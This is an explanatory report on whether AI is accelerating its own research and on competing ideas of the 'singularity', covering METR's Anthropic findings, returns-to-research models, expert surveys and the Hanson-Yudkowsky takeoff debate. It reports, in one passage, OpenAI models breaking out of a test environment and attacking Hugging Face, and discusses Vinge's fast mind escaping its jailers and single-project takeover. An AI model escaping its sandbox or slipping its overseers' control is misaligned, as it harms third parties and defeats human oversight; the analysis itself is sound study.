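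METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

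The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the lower figure misleading.

The technology writer Ramez Naam has also questioned Anthropic's scores. Mythos Preview, an early version of the model in Redwood's title, seemed to jump well above the trend. The jump looked smaller when Naam used another Claude model to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public version of the index. Most of the older scores in his graph match the published numbers, but at least one does not. Mythos Preview was also reportedly larger than earlier models, and a single increase in size could produce a jump that later models would not repeat.

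METR's newer data count against the idea of a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who saw only public models could still argue for that view. Including the unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, outsiders cannot check those models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

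Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI, which created the index, found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI systems did little of the research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more use of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. METR's baseline begins at about the same time, so the recent doubling comes on top of that faster pace.

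METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain and thinks that other causes mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) replies that computing power for experiments matters too. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has good reason to buy more chips for testing them.

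To show the effect, Tadepalli borrows a formula from the Redwood essay, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

By this formula, labour alone would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If computing power grows at the same rate as labour, doubling both is enough, and nearly half the gain comes from the extra chips. Tadepalli calculates that in that case AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50%, and says this result doesn't depend on the exact formula.

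AI may still have caused the whole speed-up indirectly, by making extra chips worth buying. But a software-driven intelligence explosion has to keep going without more chips, so Tadepalli is right to count the extra chips separately when assessing that possibility.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. The company said in its share-offering documents of early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted material. A central estimate of about two has a wide margin on either side, so nobody can say confidently whether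 the company has met the threshold.

### Whether a faster pace feeds on itself

A single doubling of the pace does not show that progress will keep speeding up. Good research tools can double a laboratory's speed once without speeding it up any further. This is why Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow full automation of AI research, even though he now expects that automation much sooner than before.

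Davidson divides the loop into three links. Better AI systems supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better systems. He found the recent evidence most impressive for the first link, since a moderate rise in the index accompanied a large rise in labour. He argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should instead become more optimistic about the third link, because progress must then have become easier to make. Tadepalli's argument allows another explanation, in which extra chips from outside the loop raise the pace without any link becoming stronger.

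### Diminishing returns

Whether the loop accelerates after full automation depends mainly on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Economists estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. When both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if software efficiency doubled every 12 months and the number of researchers doubled every 18, r would be 1.5.

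Chan and colleagues rely mainly on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last is entirely above 1. Davidson and Houlden had earlier estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Several known problems could bias the figures:

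- Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some improvements work well only in very large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much less at small scale. If researchers had to work with a fixed number of chips, r would probably be lower than the historical data suggest.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, or in the software tools around it. Counting them would raise r.
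- Ho and Whitfill measured labour by the number of different authors who had published in a field. Drawing the field too narrowly or too broadly can push the result in either direction.
- The estimates use the efficiency of training models. The size of an artificial workforce depends more directly on the efficiency of running them, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar.

Chan and colleagues' figure of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation follows from the average of the three estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β) = 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, when the software is about 370 times as good. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as at the recent pace, the total is about 17 months. A year of progress at today's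 speed would then take about five weeks.

By the time the pace has risen tenfold, the model is close to breaking down, because it reaches infinity only two months later, at 19 months. Small changes in r also change the result a lot. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
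|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.2 | 87% | 2.6 years | 90,000-fold |
| 1.1 | 93% | 5 years | 8-billion-fold |
| 1 | 100% | Never | – |

The values of r near the bottom of the table are weaker support for an explosion than the fact that they exceed 1 suggests. To produce a tenfold speed-up, an r of 1.9 has to hold through fewer than four doublings, but an r of 1.1 has to hold through about 33. That is an immense amount of progress, and r must fall below 1 at some point.

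The calculation is conservative in starting from today's pace, since replacing thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would presumably speed up research at once. But these equations have described economies that grow by a few per cent a year reasonably well, and they may not hold for such a large and sudden rise in labour.

### Computing power for experiments

Adding researchers helps little if they have to wait for the same chips. To find out whether an idea improves a large model, researchers usually test it on smaller ones first. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if these experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms do not remove this bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the large runs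 by the same factor.

It is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and a large AI workforce might get better at this, choose its experiments more carefully, or find improvements that need no experiments. But small tests may reveal little about methods that work only at the largest scale.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that researchers already have more ideas than they have chips to test them. Security restrictions cut the computing power for experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week, and work on other models soon took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This does not show how much slower progress would be with fewer chips.

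Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the strictest views about this bottleneck, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into it. Computing power could still become a limit somewhat later, which he always considered more plausible. But if Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments grew along with labour, Davidson's case against the strictest views is weaker, because the doubling did not come from labour alone. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

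### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

AI has learned mostly from human-written text, and the supply of new text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around these limits by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. In biology, such feedback can require slow and expensive laboratory work. Automating AI research could therefore produce systems that are superhuman at it long before they are superhuman at everything else.

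Some research tasks may resist automation, and people would come to spend most of their time on them. Nobody has good data on which tasks these are or how much they would slow the rest. Economic models suggest that they need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the other tasks fast enough. Most of the evidence that AI will do so is extrapolation. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete projects that take a person several months. Mowshowitz quotes a faster forecast by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on automated research and projected that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

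Such a curve is hard to extend because AI takes over the easier tasks first. A rise in the share from 1% to 26% in five months is weak evidence about the last few per cent, which would set the pace of everything else. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's own update on public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the measurements are also getting less reliable as the systems improve.

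Long training runs are another possible limit because they set a minimum generation time. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would span as much progress as two and a half years do now, so a new model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished. Developers would have a strong reason to shorten such runs or work around them. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much the runs would slow the loop as a whole.

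Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching that point. This fits the evidence from Anthropic, where AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research. It is still unclear whether the process would sustain itself with a fixed number of chips, because estimates of r could fall on either side of 1.

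### What AI researchers expect

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop in July 2025, before most of these measurements existed. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes how experts there disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. Some saw AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks would follow.

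Seventeen of the 25 expected much the same path, with AI first helping with programming, then handling parts of a research project under human direction, and finally running whole projects by itself. One professor predicted that people would then be the bottleneck and that companies would do everything they could to remove them. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when it would happen and whether growth would become explosive, with academics more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies.

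The sample probably overstates how seriously AI researchers in general take the idea. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They chose some for their publications on self-improving AI, and found ten through personal contacts and recommendations, partly from a training programme in AI safety. The definition they read out was also fairly weak. It described an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth, so people who accepted it need not have expected anything faster than exponential.

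Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with AI that could speed up research, ten expected them to keep it for internal use and four expected them to release it. The other six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected internal use mostly thought that a company would not want to help its competitors, or would get more value from its limited chips by using them for its own research. Others said that companies that need to raise billions of dollars a year could not hold back their best product.

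If the ten are right, people outside the companies will see an acceleration late and only in part. Even experts who follow the subject closely can misjudge it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

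## The singularity as an event

People who treat the singularity as an event have different events in mind. Four are common: a machine surpasses people in all intellectual work, AI research runs without people, forecasting fails, or human affairs change irreversibly. These could happen at different times. For example, AI could run its own research while people were still better at some other work, and human affairs could change irreversibly before either happened. People could therefore agree on exactly how fast AI research is speeding up and still disagree about whether the singularity has occurred.

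### What each marker would look like

The classic example of a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual work is Good's ultraintelligent machine. Vinge uses a similar marker for the singularity but would also accept enhanced people. The event would be hard to recognise because no series of tests can cover all intellectual work, although a single task that people still do better would show that it hasn't happened. AI's abilities are also so uneven that a system would probably be far ahead of people at most tasks before it caught up at the last few. The important changes might therefore come years before it caught up at the last task, and people might not notice when it did.

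*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, an Axios news report from August 2026, uses AI research without people as the marker. It describes full recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, sets a stricter test, requiring the process to continue without human intervention, using only computing resources, power and data. A company could observe this at the time because it would know which decisions its staff still made, but outsiders would depend on what it published. The change has a date if the company keeps people in charge and then withdraws them all at once, but it is a period with no obvious end if AI takes over one task after another.

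Ulam's 1958 sentence describes an irreversible change. Altman seemed to mean something similar when he wrote in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, since nothing comes back from beyond one. But Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took him to mean instead the point at which AI begins to improve itself. People could not be sure a change was irreversible while it was happening, because whether they can reverse it depends on what they manage to do later. Similarly, the exact position of an event horizon depends on everything that will fall into the black hole, so nobody could locate it while crossing. The change might come in a moment, through a disaster, or over decades, as people came to depend on machines they no longer understood.

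The failure of forecasting is Vinge's marker, and the hardest to pin down, because it concerns what observers know as well as what happens.

### Whether forecasting has to fail

Vinge's 1993 essay calls the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argues by analogy with animals, which often adapt no faster than natural selection because they have to try things out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals. The analogy suggests how large the change might be, but it doesn't show that the change would be completely unpredictable.

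The strong form of the claim is that only an equally intelligent mind could predict a superhuman one. Yudkowsky's 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, and by the same reasoning people could not predict everything a more intelligent mind would do.

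Yudkowsky replied in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that the strong claim is right about an intelligent agent's individual actions but wrong about their result, which can still be predicted. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. In any position, he would guess the same next move for either player, but he confidently expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict the turns but knows where the car will end up.

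To make such a prediction, the visitor has to know what the driver wants and trust that the driver can achieve it. The rules of chess define winning, but nothing comparable defines what a superhuman mind would want. Without knowing its goals, people could predict only that it would succeed at something. In 1998 Bostrom suggested that forecasters might infer those goals by asking who is likely to build the first superintelligence and what those people care about, since it will have its makers' values unless they make a serious mistake. The prediction would then depend on whether developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend.

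Bostrom made his suggestion in an exchange organised by the economist Robin Hanson, who thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson describes inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week open discussion followed on a mailing list. I. J. Good was invited but did not take part.

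The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that prediction doesn't require certainty. Nobody could be sure before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. The future would be unpredictable only if people had no reason to think any outcome more likely than another. Physics already rules some outcomes out. If relativity is correct, a faster-than-light signal would make it possible to send messages into the past, so even a superhuman mind probably can't send such a signal. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could predict what would happen to politics and economic life.

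Bostrom argued that if several independent superintelligences competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour, as they do for firms that have to cover their costs. However, he suspected that there might be only one. Physics and competition narrow the range of possible futures, but they leave open nearly everything people would most like to know, such as whether they would survive or be free.

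Hanson disputed the comparison behind the strong claim, that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Since people can think abstractly, someone could explain a more powerful mind to them in general terms, though perhaps slowly. Groups of people also understand things that none of their members understands alone.

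In the open discussion, Finney (1998) replied that even insects predict people to some extent. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, which works quite well for avoiding people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have lived off human society for a very long time. These examples show that a simple mind can predict the part of a complex one that matters to its survival as long as conditions stay the same, but insects' instincts did not prepare them for insecticide.

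Vinge wrote that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was willing to defend a mild one, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively less knowable than in the past. He had also begun to find a tamer sort of superhuman plausible, one with a conscious mind much like a person's and extraordinarily good intuition.

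The mild claim is easy to believe but makes a poor marker, because it sets no threshold. Without one, the date can move far in either direction, as two other contributors to the mailing list showed. Michael Lorrey thought people's power to imagine the future would grow along with their technology, so the singularity would always lie ahead. Damien Sullivan thought it had arguably happened already, since companies build things such as the Boeing 747 that no single person fully understands. To make the marker observable, someone would have to measure how many years ahead forecasters still do better than guesswork, and in which fields. That number could fall steadily for decades without reaching zero.

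### Sudden and gradual versions

Vinge expected the singularity to be a sudden event. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that it could begin while researchers were only adjusting a few settings in a program. Five years later he ranked the possibilities by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a very fast takeoff in systems made of many small connected parts first, and no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage very complex software. Gentler routes, such as people and technology slowly merging into one larger organism, ranked lower. He hoped he had the order wrong, because a slow transition would be "ever so much safer". The worst case he could imagine was a sudden takeoff during an arms race, with each side convinced that the first superintelligence would bring final victory and taking enormous risks in the last hours.

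The philosopher Max More, another of the thirteen, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence that appeared overnight would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. This objection is about effects on the world, so there could still be a sudden event inside a laboratory that changes little outside for years. People would then give the singularity very different dates, depending on whether they went by the laboratory event or its effects outside.

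Vinge also named signs that should appear before the singularity. One was that engineers would stop specifying exactly what large systems do and start using less predictable methods closer to biology. Within ten or fifteen years, people might best describe the most powerful systems in terms of animals. This was a good forecast. Developers now train neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and must test them to find out what they can do. Another sign was that the best research organisations would no longer be short of scientists and engineers. A third was lasting unemployment caused by technology, rather than jobs moving from one industry to another.

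The best-known gradual version is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which argues that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it was much less weird than one would expect. People quickly get used to each new ability, he wrote, and go from amazement that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a beautiful novel. He predicted that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, but that the decade will probably be wildly different from any before it in other ways. He argued that progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but follows one smooth curve.

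If the curve is smooth, no point on it is the start of a takeoff, so Altman's essay gives no way to check its opening claim. He also relies heavily on people's ability to adapt, but people can get used to a change without controlling it, even one that slowly takes decisions out of their hands. The change may also not be gentle. Altman allows that AI might do a decade's worth of research in a month, which would be 120 times the normal pace. He calls AI's help with research at the time of writing only "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and the essay gives little evidence that a more developed version would be gentle too.

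### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

According to Klainerman, Musk declared in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and Axios reports that by January 2026 he was saying it had arrived. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers to speak of "the AI exponential", which describes a rate of growth and doesn't commit him to any event.

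In May, Jack Clark, also of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor (Clark, 2026). In October, he told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting to expect significant and rapid change. *Import AI 477*, the issue of his newsletter that prints the lecture, calls it evident that the world is in the early stages of the singularity (Clark, 2026). Clark thus considered the singularity to have begun while people still ran the research.

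By December Altman had retreated slightly. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that he now places humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Taken literally, this contradicts what he said in July. But he may have had a different marker in mind, since he was talking about models much smarter than people and what might go wrong if someone were to "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement.

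The achievements behind these statements are of two kinds, and the first is failures of control. Altman's July interview came out days after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk made his remark that week in reply to a post that mentioned the attack. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech, who was not persuaded and argued that a singularity would also require AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. These models were still working on a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

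The other achievements are discoveries, especially in mathematics. In August OpenAI said that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems. In September it announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. That week Anthropic and OpenAI also posted separate proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about how hard certain algebraic calculations are.

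In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) uses these results to argue that AI now produces new knowledge, that some of this knowledge helps to build better AI, and that this loop is what "singularity" always meant. The first claim is now hard to deny. For the second, he cites a proof from October that very large matrices can be multiplied in far fewer steps than anyone had known. Matrix multiplication is the basic operation of modern AI, but the result concerns how the work grows as matrices become extremely large, and such methods often bring no gain at the sizes that real chips handle. AI's help with ordinary programming and experiments is much better evidence of a loop than its most famous theorems.

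Klainerman doubts that the theorems show anything about a loop. Today's systems improve at objectives that people supply, and he asks what the objective would have been for discovering calculus or evolution. This objection is weaker than it looks, because natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction and still produced the people who discovered both. His comparison with research on the origin of life is stronger. Chemists can make many components of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another. Similarly, machines may be able to do many parts of AI research but still need people to coordinate them.

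The people who announce the singularity also stand to gain from it, because companies that need enormous sums for chips benefit when investors believe that a historic change is under way. Axios reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company named after what it plans to build, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post based on a Ticker News item, reports that on 22 November Musk wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed improvement in the safety of Tesla's self-driving software. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound like pitches, and that his essay *The Gentle Singularity* treats AI as "all upside". The criticism of the essay is a little unfair, because it predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and calls for the alignment problem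 to be solved first.

Self-interest is a reason to discount the announcements, but it doesn't make them false, and some of them don't help to sell anything. Clark writes openly about his own culpability. Altman now wants a limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that people can still understand it and make good predictions. He called this a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman wants AI laboratories to agree on common limits to how fast AI improves itself, which would also restrain OpenAI's rivals.

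### The four markers in December 2026

No machine yet surpasses people in all intellectual work. Musk reportedly wrote in November that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived, but GPT-6 still fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days, and even one such task means it does not surpass people in everything. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may come as soon as 2027. AI comes closest in mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted at a congress in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proving theorems.

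AI research also needs people. In August, people still chose the goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure, and most of Anthropic's research needed more than high-level supervision. In November, agents in a Google system called Cogentic posted six papers in mathematics and computer science on one day, and Google says that people contributed only the initial prompt. But improving AI also takes chips and long training runs, and it requires judgements about what is worth building, which can't be checked the way a proof can.

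Forecasting has become harder, but it has not failed. In August Anthropic reported a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and made clear that Claude had not proved it. The announcement of a full proof came only three months later, which few people would have predicted. But Altman had written in a 2025 essay that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and it did. Even in December, while saying how hard it is to have intuitions about models much smarter than people, he predicted that AI would bring nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, sums up the mood in Silicon Valley as a belief that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. People who cannot keep up with events may still know roughly where they are heading.

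Nobody can say yet whether human affairs have changed irreversibly. Some changes are certainly permanent, since a theorem stays proved and people will not forget how to train a large model. But human affairs as we know them have continued. In proposing limits, Altman assumes that people can still decide how far AI should go. If they try to impose limits and can't, historians may conclude that the change became irreversible before December 2026 without anyone noticing.

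## The singularity as a being

Altman's proposed limit on how intelligent AI is allowed to become would apply to minds, and Vinge also defined the singularity by the arrival of minds greater than human ones. If the singularity is a being, people need to know what kind of mind it would have and whether there would be one such being or many.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge's 1993 essay lists four ways in which technology could produce superhuman intelligence:

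- Computers could "wake up" and be more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network could wake up together with its users.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge called work on networks and interfaces *intelligence amplification*. He thought it was a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Of the projects he listed, the internet was advancing fastest, and he thought it might bring about the singularity first.

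The first route has advanced furthest so far. The internet has connected billions of people without any sign of waking up, and its main contribution to superhuman intelligence may be the text that developers used to train their models. "Waking up" is also a vague test because it suggests consciousness, while most of what Vinge expects from the new minds depends only on what they can do.

### Faster minds and different minds

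Vinge calls a mind *weakly superhuman* if it is like a human one but runs much faster. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times as fast as the jailers. One day for the jailers is about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would have time to think of helpful advice that also led to release. Vinge concludes that nobody could safely keep such a mind locked up. He also guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of thought.

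A *strongly superhuman* mind would differ from a human one in kind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He found strong superhumanity hard to describe, but expected such minds to exchange information far faster than speech allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and the self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

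The dog example is less convincing for people. Human brains have changed little in fifty thousand years, but in that time people went from stone tools to general relativity, because they can record what they learn and build on one another's work. A fast mind of human quality could do the same, and might eventually design a strongly superhuman one. Engineers can also copy software, pause it and connect it to other programs, so even a human-level AI would have some of the abilities that Vinge reserved for strong superhumanity.

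### A single dominant machine

Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine" as if one would be enough, and Yudkowsky long pictured something similar. In a 2011 debate he called it "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he had borrowed. In this scenario, a small team combines a few deep insights of its own with published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI improves until it is far ahead of the rest of the world.

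Bostrom calls this possible outcome a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A machine or a world government could fill that role. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK* (Yudkowsky, 2008), the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that Bostrom's examples even include a widely shared moral code, provided it comes with ways of spreading and defending itself. Another commenter replied that by such a broad definition the world was already a singleton, and that nobody would object to keeping it that way.

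A singleton could be a moral code rather than a being, and a superhuman being might not be a singleton, because it could have equally capable rivals. Whether there will be one superhuman mind is therefore a separate question from whether there will be one supreme power, although a mind without equals would be well placed to become that power.

### Whether one project would pull ahead

The best-known argument about this began in late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 debate. "Foom" is their word for a sudden, local takeoff. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later post comparing their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that AI would probably improve within weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything around it, and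 could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades. Hanson thought the chance of this was small, but large enough that somebody should work on it.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another, keeping the results to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could show the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to displacing anybody. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually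 come from a big community of builders and users.

Hanson also compared three occasions when growth sped up enormously. The first humans displaced all their rivals. When farming spread, perhaps half of the change came from farmers taking over land and half from their neighbours copying them. The Industrial Revolution gave northern Europe a large advantage, but the places that industrialised first needed one another's goods, and others could copy them. Hanson thought the advantage of going first had shrunk mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected such leaks to continue.

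Yudkowsky thought that AI would be more like the arrival of human brains than like farming or industry. He thought the speed at which a competitor could use its output to increase its ability to produce more was what mattered. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could rewrite the system that does its thinking. Yudkowsky pointed out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same architecture, so a modest change in a mind can have enormous effects. Hanson replied that this fourfold difference was far too little evidence that improvements to minds avoid diminishing returns.

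They also disagreed about how much AI projects would share. Yudkowsky observed in 2011 that projects mostly wrote their own code and took little from one another. In this way, the projects resembled species, which exchange genes only among their own members, rather than companies in a trading economy.

Part of this dispute depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one three months behind the other. If growth is exponential at 10% a year, the leader is always about 2.5% more capable. If growth is hyperbolic, starting at the same rate and reaching infinity after ten years, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower after 9 years, 3.5 times after 9.9 years and 26 times after 9.99 years. Any faster-than-exponential growth widens the ratio, even if it never reaches infinity. A small lead could therefore become decisive, but only if the follower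 can't copy the leader in the meantime.

The years since the debate look more like what Hanson predicted. The leading AI systems came from large companies with huge stocks of chips, and nearly all of them use the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Rivals still reach some results at almost the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their two November proofs. But Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens once AI does the research itself, and people still run that research. Companies have also become more secretive, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show, and Hanson's argument weakens as less information leaks.

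### A society of AI systems

A company that did pull ahead might own millions of AI systems instead of one great mind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call the idea of a single mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the whole economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe.

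Some researchers expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they compare its growth to that of a city. An agent with a hard task could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results.

The fact that intelligence grew through social groups in the past is weak evidence about how it will grow in the future. Animals and people could never copy a brain or enlarge it at will, so joining a group was their only way to think beyond the limits of one brain. AI developers can also copy a system or make it larger.

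Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote. The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models from the same families. They then used another AI model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, or one view contradicting another. After the researchers allowed for length, questions with answers appeared more often in the reasoning models' output than in their ordinary counterparts', by about 35 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 46 for QwQ-32B.

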